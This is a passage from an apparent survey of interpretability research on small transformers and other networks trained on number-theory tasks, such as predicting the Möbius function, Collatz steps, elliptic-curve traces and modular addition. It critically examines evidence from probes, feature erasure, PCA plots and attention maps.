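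Unlike μ, the function μ² correlates strongly with the simplest wave, (−1)ⁿ. Even squarefree numbers make up 20.3% of all integers and odd ones 40.5%, so the average of μ²(n)(−1)ⁿ stays at about −0.20 however large the numbers get. For μ the same average tends to zero, because the values 1 and −1 cancel among both even and odd numbers. A residue feature can therefore help predict whether *n* is squarefree, but no single wave in *n* gives useful information about the sign of μ(n).

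The 51% accuracy on μ doesn't contradict the theorem. If 1 and −1 are equally likely, guessing 0 gives the smallest expected squared error, even for a number that is certainly squarefree. Detecting squarefree numbers therefore improves accuracy in choosing among −1, 0 and 1, but doesn't reduce the squared error.

But the theorem doesn't cover Lowry-Duda's models. These transformers learn their own embeddings, and they were given numbers only up to 10¹³, while 100 remainders can represent numbers up to about 10²¹⁹. Pozdnyakov says that such transformers fall outside the theorem's assumptions but expects them to fail as well. Lowry-Duda has posed the challenge of distinguishing μ(n) = 1 from μ(n) = −1 more than 51% of the time, using inputs that can be computed quickly from *n*.

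### Predicting the next factorization

Another way to study factorization is to show a model many numbers in a row and have it predict what comes next. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (Breccia, Gerace and colleagues, 2025) represents each integer as a tree that records the shape of its factorization but not which primes occur in it.

They wrote each tree as a string of 1s and 0s. A prime factor that occurs once is written as 10, so every prime is 10, and 6, 10, 14 and 15 are all 1010. If a prime has an exponent larger than 1, the string for the exponent goes between the 1 and the 0. So 4 = 2² is 1100, and 12 = 2² × 3 is 110010. A number is squarefree exactly when its string consists of repeated 10s.

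Breccia and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on the strings for the integers up to 10¹¹, in order. The model has 87 million parameters, many more than most models in this literature. Given a long stretch of the sequence, it predicted about 40% of the following strings correctly, while a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model, predicted just under 10% correctly. The transformer did equally well on numbers near 10¹⁵, far beyond its training data. On some stretches, though, its accuracy fell to the level of the simpler model.

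The model was less successful with primes. It identified about three in ten of them, and about three in ten of its "prime" predictions were right. Its most common mistake was confusing primes with other squarefree numbers.

Breccia and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned that four consecutive integers can't all be squarefree. The rule holds because one of the four is always divisible by 4. When they replaced the end of a real sequence with up to three squarefree numbers in a row, the model assigned the result about the same likelihood as a real sequence. With more than three, the likelihood fell sharply. They interpret this to mean that the rule affects the model's probabilities, but say it doesn't show that the model represents the reason for the rule.

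Remainders could explain much of this pattern. Every fourth number is divisible by 4 and every ninth by 9, so the strings contain repeating cycles. From a few dozen strings, a model could infer the next number's remainders modulo 4 and 9 and rule out many possible answers without knowing the number itself. The cycles are the same near 10¹⁵ as near 10¹¹, which would explain why accuracy doesn't fall. Reliance on remainders would also explain the trouble with primes, since remainders modulo small numbers can't distinguish a large prime from a product of two large primes. No one has tested this yet. Breccia and colleagues plan to probe the internal vectors, and a probe for the remainder modulo 4 would be a good first test.

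### An evenness neuron

Models can also learn number properties from lists that people have compiled. Ryskina and Knight (2021), in *Learning Mathematical Properties of Integers*, trained an LSTM to continue about 300,000 sequences from the *On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences*, which includes the primes, the Fibonacci numbers and many more obscure sequences. In the embeddings, they found an "evenness neuron", a single entry that is generally positive for even numbers and negative for odd ones. Between 1 and 50 there are only a few exceptions, including 1.

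They then fitted linear probes to the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 1000 and tested the probes on the embeddings of 1001 to 2000. They did the same for embeddings from FastText, which learns a vector for each number from the numbers that appear near it. The version in the table had no access to the digits.

| Property | Always giving the more common answer | LSTM, best single entry | LSTM, whole vector | FastText, whole vector |
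|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 50% | 69% | 93% | 100% |
| Divisible by 3 | 67% | 67% | 71% | 98% |
| Divisible by 4 | 75% | 76% | 81% | 98% |
| Prime | 87% | 86% | 95% | 100% |

A single entry predicts evenness fairly well, but the whole vector predicts it much better. The information is therefore spread over many entries, and the name "evenness neuron" makes it sound more concentrated than it is.

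The result for primes shows that a probe can detect a property the model never computed. FastText does no division and treats each number as an unrelated symbol, but primes appear together in many of the encyclopedia's sequences, which is presumably enough to give them similar vectors. A probe can then recognise primes with perfect accuracy, although the people who compiled the sequences did the primality testing.

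The input to *IntSeqBERT* (2026), a later model trained on the same encyclopedia, includes the remainders modulo every number from 2 to 101, encoded as sines and cosines. Finding residue features inside that model would be even weaker evidence of what it learned, because its designers supplied them in the input.

### Counting points on elliptic curves

The numbers that Babei and colleagues' transformer reads and predicts are called traces of Frobenius. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. For most primes *p*, we can count the pairs (*x*, *y*) that satisfy the equation modulo *p* and add one for an extra point "at infinity". The trace of Frobenius at *p* is

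a_p = p + 1 − (number of points).

For the curve *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 modulo 5, the right side is 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4 when *x* is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The numbers 1 and 4 each have two square roots modulo 5, while 3 has none, so eight pairs (*x*, *y*) satisfy the equation. The point at infinity brings the count to nine, so a₅ = 6 − 9 = −3.

Counting points is easy when the curve's equation is known, but the model is given only the traces at the other 24 primes below 100. For curves of limited conductor, an integer that measures a curve's size, enough traces determine all the rest, but no efficient method is known for finding the missing traces from the given ones.

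Babei and colleagues trained a model on about 3.5 million sets of traces from curves with conductors below a million. The model predicted a₉₇ correctly 49% of the time, while the most common value makes up 8% of cases. They also reduced the predicted and true values modulo 2, 3 and 4 and calculated a correlation score for each modulus. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth.

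| Trace and model | Full value | Modulo 2 | Modulo 3 | Modulo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₂, encoder only | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| a₃, encoder only | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| a₉₇, encoder only | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| a₂, encoder and decoder | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Parity is also prominent in the embeddings. The model reads each trace as a sign and a number from 0 to 19, and PCA of the number embeddings clearly separates even from odd. In the models for a₃ and a₉₇, it also separates multiples of 4 from the other even numbers. Babei and colleagues conclude that the models probably predict the parity of the trace as an intermediate step.

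Sign errors are a simpler explanation for some of the pattern in the scores. The models often predict the right size but the wrong sign, and ignoring signs raises the score for a₉₇ from 0.47 to 0.63. Predicting −5 instead of 5 leaves the parity right but makes the remainders modulo 3 and 4 wrong. Predicting −2 instead of 2 also leaves the remainder modulo 4 right. Sign errors therefore do the least harm modulo 2, as the table shows. They can't explain everything, because the parity score of 0.80 is well above 0.63, which suggests that the model often gets the parity right even when it gets the size wrong.

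Parity is also natural to learn here. For an odd prime *p*, the trace is even exactly when x³ + Ax + B has a root modulo *p*. If the cubic has a whole-number root, the trace is even at every odd prime that doesn't divide the conductor. A model given only even traces can therefore predict that another is even without counting points. Babei and colleagues trained models to predict only the parity, and these were right about 94% of the time for most primes.

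In the model with a decoder, the encoder embeddings separate numbers by parity and by divisibility by 3, which gives clusters related to remainders modulo 6. Yet the model predicts a₂ modulo 3 slightly worse than a₂ itself. The clusters describe the input numbers, and such features need not help the model predict the answer.

### A shortcut through related curves

The training data also contain a shortcut unrelated to remainders. Multiplying y² by a constant gives a related curve, called a quadratic twist. For example, 2y² = x³ + x + 1 has only three points modulo 5, so its trace is 3 instead of −3. Except at a few primes, a twist can change the sign of a trace but not its size. If the training data contain a twist of a test curve, the model only has to find the sign of the missing trace.

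Babei, Shah and Kebe (2026), in *Twist Class Redundancy Drives the Prediction of Traces of Frobenius*, turned this into a lookup program. For each test curve, the program finds the curve's twists in the training data and takes the size of the missing trace from them. It then predicts the sign from other pairs of twists whose signs match or differ in the same places. It scored 0.79 for a₉₇, compared with the transformer's 0.47 (0.51 in the later paper). The program identifies twists from a label that the transformer doesn't receive, but the sizes of a few traces are also enough to identify many twists.

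Looking up twists would explain why the transformer often gets the size right and the sign wrong. But the program shows only that such a method can produce similar scores. Babei, Shah and Kebe acknowledge that it doesn't show what the transformer does. They have released a dataset with only one curve from each family of twists. A model trained on it couldn't use this shortcut, so a large drop in its score would suggest that the original model did.

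### A shortcut that is a known formula

A statistical shortcut can also involve real calculation. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the rank of an elliptic curve from its first 128 traces, scaled to a common size. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many points with rational coordinates, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The model was right for about 99% of curves of each rank.

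The transformer was right for 98.9% of the curves that had no twist or equivalent curve in the training data. Looking up twists can't explain this accuracy, because twists of the same curve often have different ranks, and a lookup program was right only 50.4% of the time.

Number theorists already had a rule of thumb for this task, the Mestre-Nagao sum:

S = (1/log B) × Σ a_p (log p)/p, over the primes p < B that don't divide the conductor.

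As *B* grows, the sum should approach 1/2 for rank 0 and −1/2 for rank 1. Konda found a neuron in the second layer whose weights on the traces follow almost the same order as the weights in this formula, with a rank correlation of 0.997. This match is more specific evidence than a cluster in a PCA plot, because it involves a named quantity that mathematicians use for the same purpose.

The sum still isn't an algorithm in this report's sense, because with a limited number of primes it sometimes gives the wrong rank. It also doesn't fully describe the model. If we pick one curve of each rank at random, the sum orders them correctly about 95% of the time, and the model more than 99% of the time.

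Konda's patching experiments also show that the attention map is a poor guide to which traces matter. The trace a₃₁ had the largest effect on the answer, but the attention head shown gave it almost no weight and attended most to a₁₁, which had little effect.

The neurons that best predict rank may not be the ones the model relies on most. A probe that uses only 20 of the 512 neurons in the second layer's MLP orders 99.2% of such pairs correctly. The 20 neurons that contribute most to the model's answer order only 95.6% correctly when combined using the model's own output weights.

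## Does the model use the residue features that are found in it?

A model can contain a residue feature without using it. The clusters modulo 6 in the elliptic-curve models may be an example. In the pseudo-random number models, removing one attention head selectively destroyed the base-7 digits of the prediction, which is good evidence that those models use at least some of their residue features. Many studies report a residue feature but never test whether removing part of the model changes its predictions. Gomezjurado Gonzalez did both in a study of single Collatz steps, and withdrew part of the first version's conclusions in a later version.

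### Parity in the Collatz models

Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained an encoder-decoder transformer, with six layers in each part, to compute single Collatz steps (*n*/2 for even *n*, 3*n* + 1 for odd *n*) on numbers written in base 8. The main model was trained on only 1,000 integers, none above 10,000. Its accuracy on other integers stayed low until around step 44,000, then jumped.

By step 2,000, a linear probe on the last encoder layer could recover the input's parity with 99.7% accuracy, but the model got only 38% of its answers right. The first version of the study, from April 2026, took this gap as evidence that the encoder already held the structure the task needs and that the decoder couldn't yet use it.

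The two percentages are hard to compare, though, because the probe only has to choose between two options, while the model has to get every digit of the answer right. For even numbers this is fairly easy, because each digit of *n*/2 depends on only two neighbouring digits of *n*. In base 8, 174 is 2, 5, 6 and its half, 87, is 1, 2, 7. The last digit of 87 is 3 (half of 6) plus 4 (because the digit before the 6 is odd). For odd numbers the model has to carry. Computing 3 × 173 + 1 from the digits 2, 5, 5 involves a carry at every position and gives 1, 0, 1, 0.

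The model learned the even inputs earlier than the odd ones. It could have distinguished the two cases but failed at the carries, or it could have halved every input. An accuracy of 38% is consistent with both, so it doesn't show that the model wasn't using parity.

A more basic problem is that the last base-8 digit determines parity, so the probe may only be reading the input. The later version of the study compares the trained encoder with the raw digits and with an untrained encoder, and adds a target that the last digits don't determine.

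| What the classifier reads | *n* mod 16 | Leading digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| Trained encoder, step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Trained encoder, step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

Training adds nothing to the first column but does add to the second, because the leading digit of the answer depends on several input digits at once. The first version would have had much better evidence for learning if it had reported a probe for the leading digit instead of parity.

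The first version also reported that a probe could recover *n* mod 16 perfectly from Pythia-1.4B, a pretrained language model, before it had solved any Collatz problems. Here too, the last two digits determine the answer. In the later version, probes recovered *n* mod 8 perfectly even from a randomly initialised Pythia-160M, a smaller model of the same family. Probes for *n* mod 16 were less accurate on that random network but reached 100% after pretraining. Gomezjurado Gonzalez didn't test a randomly initialised Pythia-1.4B.

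### Random labels and random weights

An older check on probes comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with words. In a control task, every word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears, and the researcher trains the probe to predict these labels. There is no pattern to find, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. They then compute

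selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe with low selectivity might have memorised the real labels too.

In the Collatz study, probes trained on random labels as a control task scored at chance on every representation, from both the trained and the untrained encoder, so memorising can't explain the perfect residue scores. Testing whether training put the feature there requires a comparison with an untrained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reasonably treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property, but an encoder with random weights can also encode a property that is already in its input.

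It also matters what the random labels are attached to. If each integer gets its own random label and we test the probe on other integers, no probe can beat chance, so the control can't rule out any probe. Suppose we instead attach the labels to the last digit, with label A for 0, 3, 4 and 6 and label B for 1, 2, 5 and 7. A linear classifier that reads the raw digits, with one input for each digit value at each position, can learn this grouping perfectly by giving the right four inputs a positive weight. It learns parity in the same way, so selectivity would be zero. We would then know that the probe recognises the digit and that parity is just one of many groupings it could report.

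*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a similar difficulty with words. Its probe got 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points less than on the real ones, although other tests suggested that the probe was highly selective. The paper attributes this discrepancy to the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed for a random task, which is false if the representation contains the identity of the word.

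### Replacing half of the model

A defender of the Collatz study could reply that it doesn't depend on probes. Its first version also tested how changing the model affected the answers, which is causal evidence regardless of what the probes detected.

In an encoder transplant, the researcher freezes a trained encoder and trains a new decoder on top of it. In a decoder rewind, the encoder is again frozen, but the decoder goes back to its weights from an early training step and resumes from there. These are the results from the first version, averaged over several random starts:

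| Test | Random starts | With the trained encoder | Both parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder transplant | 3 | 70% by step 24,000, and 92.4% in the end | 70% by step 66,000 |
| Encoder trained in base 24, new model in base 2 | 6 | 75.1% at step 300,000 | 36.5% at step 300,000 |
| Decoder rewound to step 2,000 | 3 | 97.6% | 86.1% |
| Trained encoder with fresh decoders | 5 | 97.8% | 96.9% |

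Transplanting a trained decoder onto a new encoder didn't help, and accuracy gradually declined during training. Gomezjurado Gonzalez concluded that the delay comes from the decoder, which is slow to learn to use an encoder that is already good.

The tests show that the trained encoder helps, but they can't show that its residue features are the reason, because a transplant moves the whole encoder at once. The later version adds a necessary comparison with a frozen untrained encoder. With 1,000 training integers, accuracy after 18,000 steps, averaged over three choices of those integers, was 96.1% with the trained encoder, 26.9% with the untrained one and 37.3% when both parts trained together.

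So the trained encoder contributes something that random weights don't. But *n* mod 16 can be probed perfectly in both encoders, so the presence of readable residues alone can't explain why the trained encoder leads to 96% accuracy and the random one to 27%. Features that combine several digits, such as the leading digit of the answer, are better candidates because the trained encoder does have an advantage on them.

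With 50,000 training integers the ranking reverses. The model trained from scratch reached 99% after 1,500 steps, the decoder on the untrained encoder after 2,750, and the decoder on the encoder from the 1,000-integer model only after 5,000 or 6,000. A decoder can apparently learn to read even a random encoder quickly, given enough examples. This makes the long plateau look like a consequence of having few examples, and less like a general difficulty in reading residues. (These runs all used one learning rate, so another setting might narrow the gaps.)

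The two versions also differ on when the encoder is finished. In the first, fresh decoders reached 65% to 80% on encoders taken from steps 2,000 to 50,000, and the later encoders gave no benefit. In the second, fresh decoders trained for 1,000 steps reached 30% on the encoder from step 2,000, 60% on the one from step 50,000 and 94% on the one from step 500,000. The second result comes from a single random start, and the short training favours encoders that are easy to read. Still, it suggests that the encoder kept improving long after parity was readable, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim that the delay lies in the decoder.

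### Erasing one copy of a feature

Erasure is more specific than a transplant because it targets one feature. In the first version, Gomezjurado Gonzalez removed the parity direction from the encoder's output while the model was answering. This did the most damage during the plateau and almost none by the end of training. The suggested explanation is that the decoder relies on this direction early in training and later switches to several overlapping residue cues.

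That may be right, but the small effect at the end doesn't tell us whether the finished model needs parity. Jiang (2026) explains why with an example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model stores a binary value *y* twice, as the vector (*y*, *y*), and our probe reads the first entry. Erasing the probe's direction gives (0, *y*). If the rest of the model reads the second entry, nothing changes, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need *y*. If it reads the first, accuracy collapses, even though a new probe could still find *y*. Neither result shows what the model would do without *y*, because the erasure leaves one copy in place.

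A simple remedy for the first half of this problem is to fit a new probe to what is left after erasing the direction. When Jiang did this in small transformers and recurrent networks, the new probes were usually about as accurate as the old ones. In one transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets, erasing the direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe was still 100% accurate.

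Jiang removed features more fully by erasing a direction, fitting a new probe, erasing its direction too, and repeating this until no probe did better than chance or 100 directions had been erased. One task was to report whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd, which is addition modulo 2. Erasing a single direction had removed at most 4.9% of models' accuracy on this task and a similar one, combining permutations of three objects. Erasing the whole set removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine out of ten combinations of model and task. Erasing random sets of the same size removed no more than 4%.

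By this test, the models depended on the feature, but the test is imprecise. For the transformer on the parity task, it removed about 96 of the 128 dimensions at the chosen layer, and a new probe still identified parity with about 66% accuracy. The removed dimensions may have contained other information the model needs, even if removing a random set of the same size is harmless. One recurrent model also answered as well as before after 23 erasures, although no linear probe could find parity in it any more. It may have stored parity in a form that linear probes can't read, like the square formed by the residues modulo 4 in the earlier PCA example.

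LEACE would remove both copies in the (*y*, *y*) example at once. But it works on one list of vectors, and a model that reads digits has a separate vector for every position. A decoder could still get parity from a position the researcher hasn't edited.

Sometimes a probe finds a different feature from the one the model uses. *When and How Long?* (2026) studies language models that work out the time between two dates. A linear probe recovered the day of the year as a sine and a cosine, the same kind of circular feature as in the addition models. Erasing this feature had no effect on the answers, but performance collapsed after erasing a different set of four dimensions in the same layer, found by searching for directions that affect the answer. The two sets of dimensions were no better aligned than two random sets would be.

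### Waves that PCA creates

PCA has its own ways of misleading. One is that it can turn smooth data into waves. Suppose that the vector for each integer is the vector for the previous integer plus a small step in a random direction. Nothing in this construction repeats. Yet with many integers and many dimensions, the coordinates along the *k*-th principal component are close to a multiple of

cos(π*kn*/*N*),

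where *N* is the number of integers. The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance and the second for about 15%. A plot of the two shows a neat arch, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1.

These waves appear because the PCA coordinates depend only on the distances between the vectors. In this construction, the distance between the vectors for *n* and *m* depends only on how far apart *n* and *m* are, so the table of distances is nearly the same everywhere along the number line. PCA of vectors with such distances produces waves, for much the same reason that waves suit the shifts in modular addition. Shinn (2023) calls these waves phantom oscillations.

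However, smoothness can only produce slow waves. The first component completes half a cycle over the whole range, the second completes one, and so on. Parity isn't smooth, because it changes with every integer. Smoothness therefore can't explain the clusters modulo 2, 3 and 4 in the pseudo-random number models, or the frequency of 14 cycles per 113 steps in Nanda and colleagues' addition model. It could explain the half circle that Tao and colleagues found in the embeddings of their four-layer model, which may show only that nearby numbers have similar embeddings.

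### One plot in ten colours

The other risk arises because researchers can choose the colours. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer encoder-decoder transformer to compute *aᵇ* mod *c*, for *a* and *b* up to a million and *c* up to 100. Their best models reached about 80% on a test set with evenly spread answers.

The learning curve was a reason to look for residue features. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy rose from about 20% to 100% for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, which are the multiples of 23 up to 100. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a remainder modulo 46 is equivalent to one modulo 2 and one modulo 23, so a model that had just learned to work modulo 23 could plausibly have improved on all four moduli together.

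They applied PCA to the embeddings of the numbers 1 to 100 before and after this jump, and coloured the points by ten properties: size, parity, smallest prime factor, whether the number is prime, how many divisors it has, its remainder modulo 5, whether it is a multiple of 23, 31 or 39, and three properties related to powers. If each colouring has a 5% chance of looking meaningful by accident, and the ten are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The properties overlap, so the true figure would differ, but plotting two stages of training in both two and three dimensions gives more chances for an accidental match.

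Small groups are especially likely to look separated by chance. Only four of the numbers are multiples of 23. If each point is equally likely to fall on either side of a line, all four land on the same side one time in eight. A fairer test would choose a measure of separation beforehand, then shuffle the labels many times to see how often random groups score as well. Testing ten properties would require a stricter threshold than testing one.

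Africa and colleagues report little clear clustering for any of the properties and do not claim a match. For one property after another, they report that the numbers move towards the centre of the plot after the jump. This is a single observation about the same points, coloured by a different property each time, and it does not reveal anything specific to parity or primes.

The lack of clusters doesn't show that the model has no residue features either. The model reads numbers in base 1000, so the token 23 can be the modulus 23 or the last three digits of 750,023, and both uses share one embedding. The remainder of a six-digit number modulo 23 also depends on two tokens, so the model can only compute it in layers after the embeddings, and these plots don't cover those layers.

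The study also has causal evidence from activation patching on questions in which *c* is larger than *aᵇ*, so the answer is *aᵇ*. For each of 100 such questions, the researchers ran the model on a second question in which *c* was smaller than *aᵇ*, copied the output of one decoder attention head from that run into the run on the first question, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The heads with the largest effects formed a "circuit" made up of all the heads in the last layer. They say this circuit matches the full model's accuracy and shows that the model has learned ordinary exponentiation.

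This is weaker than it sounds, because the model could have memorised the powers. Since *c* is at most 100, the answers are below 100, and only 15 powers with a base and exponent of at least 2 are that small (from 2² to 2⁶, 3² to 3⁴, 4² and 4³, and the squares of 5 to 9).

The heads they patched also read only what the decoder has written so far. An answer below 100 is one token in base 1000, so when the model predicts it, the decoder has presumably written only markers that are the same for every question. The first layer's heads would then have the same output in both runs, and patching them couldn't change anything, which may be why early heads had little effect. They never patched the encoder, the heads that read from it or the MLPs. The paper also says that the test of the circuit patched all the selected heads together. If that means overwriting them with outputs from the second question,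 unchanged accuracy would suggest that the model *doesn't* need them. To test whether the selected heads are enough, they would have had to overwrite all the other heads instead.

### Do attention weights explain the answer?

Attention maps have caused a longer argument. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, trained on tasks such as classifying texts. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. For many texts, Jain and Wallace also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two different maps produce the same answer, we shouldn't present one of them as the reason for it.

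Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one text at a time while keeping the rest of the network fixed, which could give weights that a trained model might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention. They then put the original and artificial attention weights into a simpler model that processes each word separately. The original weights helped this model more, so they had captured something about which words matter. They also argued that an explanation can be informative without being the only one possible. On some of the datasets, though, a model with equal weights on all words did about as well, and they agreed that attention had little to explain in those cases.

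Both sides have a counterpart in arithmetic. A simple example of Jain and Wallace's point is the repeating sequence 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6, 3, in which the numbers four, eight and twelve places back all have the same remainder modulo 4 as the current one. A head that copies only this remainder has the same output whichever of them it reads, so the bright diagonal in its attention map could move from four places back to eight without changing the answer.

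But a trained model does settle on particular distances, and these can suggest what to test. Masking confirmed what the attention map suggested about copying the low bits in Tao and colleagues' model for modulus 2048, but patching contradicted the attention map in Konda's elliptic-curve model.

### Features the next token doesn't need

Some features come with the input, so even untrained networks have them. This is one reason a model can have a feature that has no effect on its answer. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) look for other reasons in training. They study models that read a sequence from left to right and predict each next token, and they call a feature useless at some position if the best possible prediction of the next token doesn't require it.

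Training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors at all positions together. For the vector at any one position, Rofin and colleagues split these adjustments into three parts:

1. Direct learning comes from the error on the very next token.
2. Pre-caching comes from errors on later tokens, which depend on this vector because attention heads read from it.
3. Circuit sharing comes from errors that don't depend on this vector at all. The model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that it needs in one place tends to appear in others.

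Rofin and colleagues tested this on sequences that begin with random tokens and continue with whichever token was most frequent in the random part. During the random part, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one, but ordinary models represented it anyway. The researchers then blocked pre-caching, by preventing later errors from adjusting earlier vectors, and circuit sharing, by using separate weights for the two parts of the sequence. Probes for the feature did worst when both were blocked. In a harder version of the task, which requires two attention layers to work together, models without pre-caching couldn't learn it at all.

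A model trained to predict a legal next move in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves shows the same effect on a larger scale. Probes can recover which squares are occupied and by whom, even for squares that make no difference to the next move, though less well. For these squares, the estimated contribution of direct learning was indistinguishable from zero, while the estimates for pre-caching and circuit sharing were positive. In small language models trained on children's stories, the contributions varied by feature. Blocking pre-caching made the models clearly worse at predicting text, but probes for parts of speech and other grammar worked about as well as before.

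Pre-caching can hide the effect of erasing a residue feature. When Tao and colleagues' model predicts the number at position 100, it reads mainly from positions 36 and 68, so the remainder it stores at position 36 is useful 64 steps later. A researcher who erased that remainder and checked only the prediction for position 37 might see little change and conclude that the model doesn't use it, even though the effect would appear at position 100.

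## Can different algorithms leave the same internal structure?

Two networks can arrange the integers on the same circles but combine them in different ways. You can't see the difference in a PCA plot of the embeddings, because it shows only the inputs to the calculation. Researchers have argued over whether this happens in modular addition, and have had a similar argument about networks that combine permutations.

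### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B has ordinary attention, while Model A has constant attention weights, so its heads can only add up the values they take from the two inputs. Both models represent each number *a* as (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) for a few frequencies *w*, but Zhong and colleagues argue that the models then use different procedures to compute the sum.

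The Clock is the rotation procedure that Nanda and colleagues proposed. It multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs, a and b, to get the point (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)), which lies on the unit circle whatever a and b are.

The Pizza adds the two vectors instead. By the usual identities,

cos wa + cos wb = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2),
sin wa + sin wb = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2).

The sum therefore has length 2|cos(w(a−b)/2)| and lies inside a disc, on a line through the centre at angle w(a+b)/2. Each possible answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

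On a 12-hour clock face, where each hour is 30°, adding the vectors for 1 and 3 gives a vector of length 1.73 at 60°. Adding those for 6 and 10, whose sum is also 4 modulo 12, gives a vector of length 1 at 240°, on the other side of the same line. The network has to double the angle, which turns both 60° and 240° into 120°, the position of 4. It can do this roughly with absolute values, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

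with an error of at most 0.17, and two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value. For one frequency, the two procedures give a possible answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c)),
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

Because of the extra factor, the Pizza fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The vectors for 1 and 7 are (0.87, 0.50) and (−0.87, −0.50), which add up to (0, 0). The vectors for 2 and 8 also add up to (0, 0), so no later step can tell the two pairs apart using this frequency alone, even though 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. The Clock can tell them apart because its products give (−0.50, −0.87) for the first pair, which is the position of 8, and (0.50, −0.87) for the second, which is the position of 10.

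With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give vectors so short that noise can obscure them. Several frequencies help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For each of its three main circles, Model A also had a helper circle with twice the frequency. On a clock face, doubling the frequency puts both 1 and 7 at 60°. Reversing that direction gives 240°, the position of their sum, 8. For 2 and 8, the same steps give 10. This works only for pairs that are roughly opposite on the main circle. The helper circles alone reached 16.7% accuracy.

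### Two tests for telling them apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measurements.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the two input embeddings. In a Pizza, the score depends only on the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect and the similarity is 100%. In a Clock with one frequency, the score responds most to changes at angle w(c−b) in a's embedding and w(c−a) in b's. The cosine similarity of these two directions is cos(w(a−b)), which averages zero over all pairs.

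Distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's score depends on a − b. It is the typical spread of that score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is 0 if the score depends only on a − b, as in a Pizza, and close to 1 if a − b makes no difference.

| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
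| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A fits the Pizza algorithm very well. When the researchers kept only one circle in its embeddings, its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the model's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

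The evidence that Model B is a Clock is less direct. With one circle, its accuracy did not depend on a − b, which is consistent with a Clock. But its gradient symmetricity is well above the zero expected of an ideal Clock. A symmetricity below 100% also doesn't prove that the model multiplies sines and cosines, because any attention weights that change with the inputs can make the two responses differ.

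Zhong and colleagues then trained many models with different attention rates, a setting that controls the mix of constant and ordinary attention. The measurements resembled those of a Pizza at low rates and those of a Clock at high rates. This change came at a higher rate in wider models. Some models fell in between, perhaps because they used a Clock for some frequencies and a Pizza for others.

These comparisons cover only models whose embeddings form clear circles. Such models made up 34% of the one-layer transformers and at most 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the other models had embeddings that formed lines or looping curves.

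### One procedure for every architecture?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of one procedure. It attributes the looping curves to PCA, which sometimes pairs components from different frequencies. Plotting waves of different frequencies against each other doesn't give a circle.

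Their procedure starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number's remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine its remainder modulo 91. A network could do this with waves, because modulo 91 a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers and a wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13.

A prime modulus can't be divided up like this, so McCracken and colleagues use looser sets in place of residue classes. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value throughout each residue class modulo 6. Modulo 67, a wave of the same frequency takes, at 0, 6, 12 and 18, the values 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961, which are close but not equal. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers like this an approximate coset (in modular addition, a coset is a residue class).

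In the approximate Chinese remainder procedure, the network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, some neurons respond to an approximate coset that contains the answer. The output adds up these neurons' contributions, and the right answer gets the largest total because every frequency contributes strongly to it.

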